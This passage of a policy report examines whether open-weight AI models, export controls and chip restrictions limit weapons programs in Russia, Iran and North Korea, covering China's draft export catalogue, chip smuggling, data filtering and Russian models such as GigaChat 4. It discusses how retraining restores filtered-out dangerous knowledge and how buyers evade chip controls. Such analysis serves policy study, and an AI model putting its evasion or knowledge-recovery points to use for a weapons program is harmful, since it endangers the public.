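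This argument is weaker for weights than for source code, which programmers write and read, because nobody writes weights line by line or can read ideas from them. But researchers exchange weights to check and extend each other's work, and no appeals court appears to have decided whether the argument covers them. Judges may also be more willing to allow restrictions when nuclear weapons are involved. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had printed much the same information.

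BIS can make exceptions to the exemption. Since 2020, it has kept export controls on files that let a machine produce a gun, even when someone posts them online. BIS could try something similar for the weights of very capable models. But Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that export controls on open models would destroy open access by forcing developers to check their users. The controls would also apply to American developers such as Amazon and Reflection but not to Moonshot, which publishes from China. A weapons program would lose little, since the best open-weight model available is not American.

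### Where a government could act

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work once developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The most direct chokepoint is before release, while the developer still has the only copy.

Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* supports mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, with a rigorous risk assessment determining how open each model should be. The EU's AI Act already works somewhat like this. It exempts open-source models from some duties unless it classes them as posing systemic risk, in which case their developers must assess and reduce that risk.

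Anthropic sells closed models, so it could gain from rules that burden its open competitors. It also concedes that testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective. Most current tests are about novices, so they are less informative about state weapons programs than tests with experts would be. But a government that tested with experts would have to decide how much help to an expert justifies blocking a release that also benefits thousands of honest laboratories.

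Hosting platforms are a weaker point of control. Most people download weights from a few websites, the largest run by the American company Hugging Face. A government could order it to remove a model or check who downloads it. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive internet forum, but copies stayed available elsewhere. Alibaba runs a similar site in China, ModelScope, which an American order wouldn't reach. A removal order may also come too late, because anyone with an ordinary office connection can download even a very large model within hours of its release, and a weapons program needs only one copy, which it can get from anyone who has the model.

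Developers need computing power to train models, and weapons programs need it to run them. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. But a shortage of chips can also encourage developers to publish their models' weights. Webster points out that Chinese start-ups struggle to serve users while training their next models, and publishing lets customers run the models on their own hardware. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, describes Beijing's support for open weights as partly a hedge against US computing export bans. So chip controls may weaken Chinese models but also give their developers more reason to publish them.

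Governments can also pressure the people and companies that build models. According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, Chinese officials discussed in July whether to make stealing or leaking model technology an offence under the National Security Law, and whether to restrict funding for AI start-ups. A law against leaks protects only models that a company keeps closed. That same month, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese developers on the Entity List. A listing does not stop a company from publishing its weights or anyone else from downloading them. A ban on American businesses using Chinese models would do even less, because it would not apply to foreign weapons programs.

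### China's draft export catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. On October 16, 2026, the ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies to it (China's Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理*, 2026). Of these, 23 are AI technologies related to large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, 12 concern solar power, and 5 concern biomedicine.

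China's draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies it covers and restrict the other 26. According to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), the bans include the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents designed for uses such as national defense. The restrictions could apply to models with 2 trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading capabilities. The draft names no models, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size.

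The capability criterion matters because size is a crude measure of capability. A developer can stay below 2 trillion parameters by training a smaller model for longer or by distilling a large model into a smaller one.

In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, a set of answers to journalists, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) explained how the rules would treat different kinds of access:

| How a foreign user gets a Chinese model | Treatment under the draft |
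|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New open release of a restricted model | License needed, but close to automatic |
| Restricted model installed locally abroad | License needed |
| Restricted model on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | License needed, but possibly automatic |
| API, website, app or a light version on the user's device | Outside the controls |

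For the automatic licenses, the ministry says companies could essentially export as soon as they file. It also promises extra help with some exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. The biomedical part of the draft would ban exports of certain technologies involving disease-causing microorganisms. This ban is closer to traditional weapons control than anything in the AI part.

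An interim rule took effect immediately and applies until the revised catalogue comes into force. Exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or pass control of its owner to a foreigner, and they must report the recipient, the destination and the intended use. An open release has no particular recipient, and the announcement does not list it among the cases that need registration.

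Developers continued to release open-weight models while the draft was out for comment. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, before comments closed on November 15. One earlier revision of the catalogue took about six months to go from draft to final text, and another took about a year.

*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), describes the draft as signalling a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open-weight models. That seems right, if the emphasis is on "potential". The draft is much milder than the options the commerce ministry had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in July, which went as far as barring public release. But if it becomes law, every new release of a restricted model will need a license, and officials could start refusing licenses without creating a new system.

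Beijing has reasons to keep allowing open-model releases. Webster lists the goodwill and attention that open models bring, the business they create for Chinese cloud companies, and the pressure they put on American competitors' prices. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's position, because the authorities already watch the Chinese internet closely. Hacking threats to Chinese interests could change it, Webster thinks. A biological threat might have the same effect, since an epidemic could reach China wherever it began.

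### What a Chinese license would mean for Russia, Iran and North Korea

Moonshot can't currently publish a model for Brazil without also publishing it for North Korea. If Beijing began to refuse open releases, it could license the weights to some foreign customers and not others, attach conditions, or withhold the next version from a government that displeased it. For a weapons program, the worst change might be losing the ability to download models anonymously, because a Chinese ministry would know which foreign organisation had requested which model and for what stated purpose.

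Russia would probably fare best, because it is a close partner of China and already buys much of its electronics there. A Russian company with a plausible commercial purpose could apply for a license and pass the weights on to a state institute. Beijing could then monitor the copy's use no better than Moonshot can monitor a downloaded model today. Iran might try the same, but it has less to offer China in return, and the United States has repeatedly sanctioned Chinese companies for supplying Iran's missile and drone programs. North Korea would have the weakest case, because China voted for UN sanctions on its nuclear and missile programs and would find a license hard to explain if it became public. North Korean hackers could still try to steal the weights from a licensed customer, who might protect them less well than the developer does.

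All three countries could keep using the hosted versions, since the draft doesn't restrict APIs or apps, but a Chinese company would then receive their questions. They would also keep every model they had already downloaded, and they could switch to American open-weight models. Given the gap between Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro, losing access to new Chinese weights would at first delay a program by about three months. The delay would grow much longer only if American developers also stopped publishing weights.

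The American and Chinese governments therefore each have a reason not to act alone. If either restricted open releases, users around the world would turn to the other country's models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in September the two governments set up a dialogue and an incident channel for advanced AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. An agreement to withhold the weights of models that fail a biological test would be a much larger step than a channel for reporting incidents.

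### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Developers could instead publish models that never learned the most dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They flagged suspicious documents with a word list, then used a small classifier to select which of those to remove. The filtering increased the computation needed for training by less than 1%.

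The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about the removed subjects and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. When the researchers retrained them on up to 300 million tokens of text about those subjects, roughly 2,500 books' worth, the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as models whose developers had added safeguards after training.

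Data filters can miss dangerous documents or throw out harmless ones. Shilov and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in *Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025). They steered dangerous knowledge into one part of the model during training, then deleted that part. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did with a common method that suppresses knowledge after training. Their models were far smaller than any frontier model. Anthropic did related research on modular training with the company AE Studio and considers the approach a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

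These methods work best against people who lack the missing knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. A state program has its own reports, test results and specialists, and can give the model whatever a task requires. It can also retrain the model. In 2025, Black and colleagues retrained the design tool Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people, the kind its developers had left out of its training data. The retrained model recovered some of the missing ability, although on one of the more worrying tasks it was only slightly better than chance.

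Filtering a model would hinder a new weapons program more than an established one. Russia inherited the people and archives of a very large Soviet program, while a government just starting would have more gaps for the model to fill. Both would still get help with software, data analysis and translation, which make up much of the everyday work, because nobody can filter out general skills without ruining the model for everyone. Filtering also works only if the developer chooses to do it, and it can't change models that are already public.

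### The case for open weights

Restrictions on open-weight models would mostly affect people who have nothing to do with weapons. An open letter defending open-weight models came out in July 2026, after Kimi K3 alarmed Silicon Valley and some US officials talked of restricting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI were among the signatories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign. The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities work with advanced models affordably, and let outsiders look for flaws that a closed developer might miss or hide.

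Open-weight models help safety research. Researchers need a model's weights to find a backdoor inside it or to test whether its safeguards survive retraining. Without open models, only the developers and a few partners could do this work.

Open weights also make countries less dependent on American suppliers. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language model projects that disclose how they were built, 19 start from an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and 4 do both. The shutdown of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed the value of this independence. The US government cannot switch off a model that a hospital in Norway runs on its own servers, but it also cannot switch off one that a sanctioned weapons program runs the same way.

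The argument about defence is more doubtful. The signatories say that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, which is convincing for software, where defenders can often fix a flaw within days of finding it. Amodei agrees with much of the letter but worries that biology favours the attacker. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, even in an emergency.

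Open models could help biological defense in countries that American companies don't serve, and in laboratories whose legitimate work on dangerous viruses sets off the filters of hosted models. A ban would immediately stop these laboratories from getting new open models. A state weapons program would lose access too, but it is more likely to have a domestic supplier, an intelligence service or a friendly government that could get it a replacement.

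## Do chip export controls limit weapons-relevant AI?

US export controls on AI chips slow China's AI industry, but they hardly hinder a weapons program that only runs a model somebody else has trained. Developers need thousands of advanced chips to train a model near the frontier, while about ten are enough to run one of the best open-weight models. The controls may still affect such a program indirectly, by delaying the Chinese companies whose models it would download.

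### What the controls restrict

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A data center chip generally needs a license for China if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Some weaker chips with high performance for their size also need a license, because a manufacturer could otherwise join several small chips to replace a big one.

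Controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many chips China can make for itself. Factories print circuits on silicon with lithography machines, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. China can't buy ASML's best machines, so its factories make AI chips with older ones, more slowly and with more waste.

The rules also depend on who receives the chip and how it will be used. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a license even for chips it will use in Malaysia. Organisations on the Entity List face further restrictions, and the end-use controls on weapons programs apply to all American chips, however weak.

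When BIS announced the first of these rules in October 2022, one reason it gave was that China used such chips and supercomputers to produce military systems, including weapons of mass destruction. But the controls cover all of China, not just its weapons laboratories. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* attributes this to military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and procurement. A ban on sales to the army alone achieves little if the army can always get the best commercial technology.

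### How the rules changed

The October 2022 rule required a license only if a chip exceeded limits on both its processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. About a month later, Nvidia offered China the A800, which had the processing power of its restricted A100 but slower connections. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that BIS put too much weight on connection speed and underestimated what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. It also underestimated Chinese manufacturing. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made in China, although the controls were meant to hold Chinese factories at 14 or 16 nanometers. (A smaller number means a more advanced process.)

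In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* dropped the connection speed test and extended the license requirement to more countries and to Chinese-owned companies abroad. BIS also added 13 Chinese organisations involved in developing advanced chips to the Entity List, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia responded with the H20, which was poorly suited to training models because its TPP is only about 2,400, but good for running finished ones because it has more memory than the original H100.

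In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor, and more chipmaking equipment to its export controls. Squire Patton Boggs says the rules are meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry.

US export policy changed several times in 2025. In April the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China. In July the administration promised to grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue. By then, Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Also in August, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended a program that let some foreign companies send chipmaking equipment to their factories in China without a license. BIS intended to let those factories keep running but not expand or modernise (*News and Updates*,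 2026).

On December 8, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the TPP of the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. BIS, which had normally refused applications for such chips, now decides them case by case. An exporter can ship at most half as much to China as it ships to American customers, a US laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen remote users. The US government takes a 25% cut (Loveless 2026, *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*).

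Under the January rule, a Chinese company may get a license for H200s in Shanghai, where the US government can inspect very little, but BIS still normally refuses one for the company's subsidiary in Malaysia. After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, some exporters seem to have thought that Chinese-owned companies abroad needed no license. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), BIS said in guidance on May 31, 2026 that the requirement had been in force continuously since November 2023.

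Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent computing power abroad that they weren't allowed to buy. The new rule on data centers restricts renting it in large amounts. It also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for companies headquartered in the US. Data centers that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license, Morrison Foerster reports. In July, BIS loosened controls on the United Arab Emirates, letting its government and certain companies receive AI chips without a license.

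The table shows the main rules as they stand in December 2026. "Chinese-owned" means that the company's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China.

| Transaction | Rule |
|---|---|
| H200 or weaker AI chips, from the United States to a customer in China | License, decided case by case |
| Stronger AI chips, such as Nvidia's B300, to China | License, normally refused |
| AI chips to a Chinese-owned company in a third country | License, normally refused |
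| AI chips to a Chinese-owned company in the United States | No license |
| AI chips to a data center that rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese-owned companies | License |
| Renting a few servers abroad to a Chinese-owned company | No license, unless the operator knows of weapons work |
| Any chip to a known biological or chemical weapons program | License |

Two bills could soon tighten export controls. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects Congress to pass both by the end of the year. The AI Overwatch Act would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the B300, out of China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would ban exports to China of a whole class of older ASML lithography machines, the most sophisticated chipmaking tools China can still buy.

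### Training a general-purpose model

The usual estimate for training is six operations per parameter per token. Making the prediction takes two of these, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four.

Most large open-weight models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the estimate of training compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token. It was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion = 3 × 10^24 operations.

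*China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If it uses the same share of them per token as Kimi K2, about 90 billion, and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, its training took about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. The parameter share and token count are guesses, but the resulting estimate is reasonable. An H200 has the same processing speed as an H100 and reaches perhaps 40% of it during training. Moonshot would then have needed about 7,800 H200s for 60 days, plus much more computing for experiments and failed attempts.

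The leading American companies no longer publish such figures, but their largest models probably took well over 10^26 operations.

### Running a large open-weight model

A weapons program that downloads a model mainly needs memory to run it. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten can hold the weights, with almost no room left for the text the model is working on. Two standard eight-chip H200 servers would leave about 850 gigabytes for that text and cost roughly $600,000 at ordinary prices.

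Two servers could support a large staff. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter in use for each token, or 180 billion operations per token for Kimi K3 under the same guess. If the 16 chips reached only 10% of their theoretical speed, they could process about 760 million tokens a day. That would give each person on a staff of 100 about 7.6 million tokens a day, or about 50 books' worth. Serving thousands of people quickly takes far more hardware, which is why estimates of the hardware cost for such models can run to millions of dollars.

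Weaker chips would also work. Fifteen H20s could hold the weights, and so could 11 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, whose sale inside China the United States does not control. A program with less money could choose a smaller model. OpenAI designed even the larger version of gpt-oss to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

### Training a biological design tool

Developers led by the Arc Institute trained the larger version of Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and similar sequences. They put the training compute at about 2.25 × 10^24 operations, roughly three-quarters of the estimate for Kimi K2, and used more than 2,000 H100s over several months. A program with two servers could not repeat that training run in any useful time.

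Most biological tools are much smaller than general-purpose frontier models. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on 128 processor cores in about 11 days. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, reflected this difference. It required developers to report general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

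| Task | Operations | H200s needed to finish in 60 days | Time on 16 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model at the old 10^26 threshold | 10^26 | About 48,000 | About 500 years |
| Train a model like Kimi K3 (estimate) | 1.6 × 10^25 | About 7,800 | 80 years |
| Train the larger Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | About 1,100 | 11 years |
| Train the smaller Evo 2, with 7 billion parameters | 10^23 | About 50 | 6 months |

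Limiting a country to a few hundred advanced chips would rule out training a leading general-purpose model there but still allow training useful biological tools. A weapons program would seldom need to train such a tool from scratch, because it can download Evo 2 and retrain it on its own data for a small fraction of the original cost.

### Evidence that Chinese developers are short of chips

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that Chinese AI companies talk about the shortage "all the time". DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

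Moonshot's pause on new subscriptions is weak evidence by itself, because OpenAI also stopped taking new ChatGPT subscribers for a few weeks in 2023, and export controls weren't the cause. Black-market prices are better evidence, because Chinese buyers wouldn't pay them if they could easily get the same chips another way. A rack of B300s cost $2.8 million on the black market in November 2026, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Renting was becoming harder too, because Nvidia had by then imposed a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers on its overseas cloud partners.

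### Smuggled and rented chips

Many chips have still got past the controls. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity ended up in China. If each chip uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is 750,000 to 1 million chips.

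Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so estimates are rough. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Court cases confirm only a small part of this. On the same day in December 2025 that Trump said China could buy H200s legally, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, or a few thousand chips.

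The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. According to McGuire, citing the *New York Times*, it started in November 2023, three weeks after BIS tightened the rules on Chinese-owned companies. A new Singapore company took over Megaspeed, and four days later Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and no data center experience, and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Because it was not Chinese on paper, suppliers could send it chips without a license.

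Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting the company's chips. But on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Huang said that Nvidia had not knowingly broken the rules and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). The Justice Department is also investigating.

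The hearing did not establish how many chips reached China. McGuire calls this the most important open question and says Huang's answers were evasive. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers. The American affiliate of Inspur may have been one of the suppliers. Inspur, a Chinese server maker, is on the Entity List, but the affiliate can buy AI chips in the United States without a license.

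Renting chips remotely was mostly legal and involved no smuggling. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a path of least resistance for restricted organisations. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, BIS began mapping how Chinese AI companies rented Nvidia chips overseas. At the Senate Banking Committee's December hearing, chairman Tim Scott named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as places where Chinese developers used American chips to speed up their work (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

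The November rule should reduce renting by large developers, but not by a program that needs only two servers. A secret program might still avoid renting, because the data center's operator controls the machines that hold the program's files.

### Can a weapons program get a few servers?

If 750,000 restricted chips have reached China, a program that wants 16 needs about one in every 47,000 of them. At November's black-market price, even a full rack of B300s would cost less than many pieces of scientific equipment. Controls on this scale raise prices for every buyer, but they hurt a company that needs thousands of chips much more than a government that needs a handful.

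The nearest thing to a direct test is China's nuclear weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which has been on the Entity List since 1997. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that the laboratory had obtained Intel and Nvidia chips at least a dozen times since 2020. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* also names it among the blacklisted organisations that kept getting access. The case suggests that banning one named buyer achieves little while other Chinese buyers can still get the product. It doesn't prove that the laboratory could have bought the most advanced AI chips, because many of the chips it obtained were ordinary products that any Chinese shop could sell. The United States has restricted the most advanced chips for all of China since 2022, but they have also kept arriving.

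Export controls may do more to slow a nuclear program's own simulations than to keep AI models from its staff. Simulating nuclear explosions takes far more hardware than asking a language model for help, and the supercomputers that weapons designers use for it are harder to get than a few AI servers. In 2015 BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List because it believed the university's supercomputers were used in nuclear explosive activities. The American company Cadence later sold the university chip design tools, and in July 2025 it agreed to pay penalties to BIS and the Justice Department.

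Keeping two servers running is easier than buying them. When Meta trained one of its Llama models on about 16,000 H100s in 2024, faulty chips and memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, a program with 16 chips would have one or two failures a year. It would need a few spares and a technician who could maintain the servers without the manufacturer's support.

AI agents could increase the number of chips a weapons program needs. A scientist who runs dozens of agents on a software project can use hundreds of millions of tokens in a day, far more than one who only asks a model questions. If weapons work comes to depend on large teams of agents, a program might use hundreds of chips instead of 16. That many chips would cost more and be harder to hide, but the program would still need far fewer than an AI developer does.

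The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. This might make controls work against small buyers, because it could reveal a single missing server, which limits on total volume can't do. The requirement would not help with chips already in China.

### Slower Chinese models as an indirect effect

Supporters of tight controls can accept all of this and still argue that the controls hinder weapons programs. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. If one of them, Moonshot, has to wait a year for enough chips to train its next model, every program that relies on its weights has to wait too, including programs in countries the chip rules don't cover.

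The time a program loses depends on how much the better model would have helped. If the new model makes work 25% faster, each month of waiting sets the program back about six days; if it doubles the pace, the setback is about 15 days. A one-year wait would therefore delay a long project by between two and a half and six months. As models improve, the same shortage of chips will delay such a program more.

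It is unclear from the history since 2022 how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI. Chinese open-weight models have probably moved closer to the frontier under the controls, which suggests that the controls did not slow them much, but with unlimited chips they might have caught up completely. And if almost half of China's AI computing power was smuggled or used remotely, the effect of a well-enforced ban is still unknown. The November rule on data centers is the first serious attempt to restrict rented computing power.

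Chinese developers can also make up for some of the missing chips through distillation, which lets them benefit from computing that American companies paid for. A chip shortage might delay their models but make them more likely to be free to download, because it gives the developers more reason to publish their weights.

American open-weight models such as Amazon's Ergo also limit the delay from chip controls, since controls on China don't slow American developers. If Chinese companies fell another half a year behind, weapons programs would switch to the American models.

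Still, the mechanism in this argument is the most plausible way for chip controls to affect weapons programs, and it counts against selling H200s to China. The Institute for Security and Technology expects those sales to help Chinese developers build better frontier models. If the developers keep publishing their weights, the sales will also help weapons programs in countries that the United States would not sell chips to.

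## What can Russia, Iran and North Korea build for themselves?

Russia can train a large language model from scratch, and its biggest bank published one in November 2026. Iran seems mostly to adapt published foreign models, and North Korea has shown no sign of having built its own.

All three governments promote "domestic" AI, which can mean training a model from scratch, retraining a foreign open-weight model on local text, or installing a foreign model unchanged on a local server. The difference hardly matters for secrecy, since a weapons program can run any of these on its own machines. But a country that only adapts or copies foreign models has to wait for foreign developers to publish something better before its own models improve much.

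### GigaChat, a Russian model trained from nothing

Sber, a state-controlled bank and Russia's largest, released its flagship model, GigaChat 4, on November 26 under a license that lets anyone use and modify it. The model has 708 billion parameters and uses about 41 billion of them per token (Antipov, 2026, *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*). Sber planned to train it on about 20 trillion tokens, up from about 11 trillion for earlier versions.

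At six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 6 × 41 billion × 20 trillion = 4.9 × 10^24 operations. That is more than Moonshot needed for Kimi K2 and about a third of the estimate for Kimi K3. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, 2,400 H100s could do it in 60 days. Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026) cites experts who put the development cost at 4 to 6 billion roubles, roughly $50 million to $70 million. Iran or North Korea could find that much money, so cost alone doesn't explain why only Russia has such a model.

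Sber's GigaChat 4 is good evidence that a Russian company can train a large model from scratch. Sber published the base model and intermediate results from its training, which would make a disguised foreign model easier to spot. This counts against the Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*, which argues that Russian companies lack the chips for such training and repeats reports that Sber's products are retrained Chinese models.

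The design still draws heavily on Chinese work. GigaChat's developers have said that DeepSeek V3 "inspired" it. Like V3, GigaChat 4 sends each token through eight of 256 specialised subnetworks and one shared subnetwork. It also uses a DeepSeek method that picks out the relevant parts of a long text instead of rereading all of it. DeepSeek had published these designs, so Sber could use them without asking permission or taking DeepSeek's weights.

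Sber's own tests show a model with very uneven abilities:

| Test | What it covers | GigaChat 4 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 80.9% | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra 64.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tasks carried out through a command line | 71.3% | Mistral's large model 77.8%, GLM-5.3 71.7%, DeepSeek 4.1 61.8% |
| DeepSWE | Long software projects | 35.4% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 74.3% |
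| HLE | Very hard academic questions | 23.9% | DeepSeek 4.1 43.4% |

GigaChat 4 is close to good Chinese models at short programming jobs but far behind them on long projects and hard science. A weapons program's software staff could therefore get much of what they need from it, but the program's senior scientists would do better to download a Chinese or American model. *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Sber left the strongest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, out of its comparison, and that no outside evaluator had yet tested GigaChat 4.

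Outsiders have judged the earlier versions harshly. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 417*, found that the open GigaChat models of the time scored well below Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Clark also found it suspicious that the closed version scored 0.871 on a coding test where the open one had scored 0.378. In 2026 GigaChat failed some fairly basic tasks set by the newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe. MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026) ranked that version 22nd on a Russian-language leaderboard. Russia's AI industry alliance, which includes Sber, runs the leaderboard, so foreign bias is unlikely to explain the low rank.

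Sber has improved quickly since then. Sber's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* reports that the new model averaged 60.1 on the bank's own tests, compared with 46.2 for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra and 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2, a model from late 2025. Sber therefore seems to be roughly six months to a year behind the Chinese developers. Since those developers are themselves months behind, GigaChat is probably a year or more behind the best closed models. This is a rough guess, because the scores depend heavily on the setup. The same page gives GigaChat 3.5 Ultra 42.6% on SWE-bench Verified, not 64.7%, perhaps because the page covers only the version that answers without lengthy reasoning.

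### The Russian models built on Qwen

Most other Russian developers start from the weights of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, and continue the training on Russian text. This saves money because most of the training has already been done. T-Bank, a private bank with a strong AI team, says it saves up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch. Yandex, Russia's main search company, says that starting from Qwen cut its training time by about a factor of ten. If adapting a model of GigaChat 4's size saved as much computing, the work could be done in 60 days with 240 chips instead of 2,400 chips.

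bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) describes tests in which Novaya Gazeta Europe traced the main Russian models to their origins:

| Developer | Model | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Sber | GigaChat | Random weights |
| Yandex | Alice AI LLM | Qwen3-235B |
| T-Bank | T-Pro 2.0 | Qwen3-32B |
| MTS, a mobile phone company | Cotype | Qwen-2.5-32B |
| Wildberries, an online retailer | BerryLM | Qwen, version not given |

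Russian companies are sensitive about relying on foreign models. In July 2026 Sber's chief executive, German Gref, publicly accused Yandex of retraining Qwen and passing it off as its own YandexGPT-5, which Yandex denied, according to Respublica. Yandex's own documentation, quoted by bne IntelliNews, supports Gref's main point, though Yandex did do a lot of further training. The AI Alliance, the Russian industry group, says its members built "a sovereign stack, independent of external suppliers", and cites T-Bank's T-Pro as evidence of Russia's maturity.

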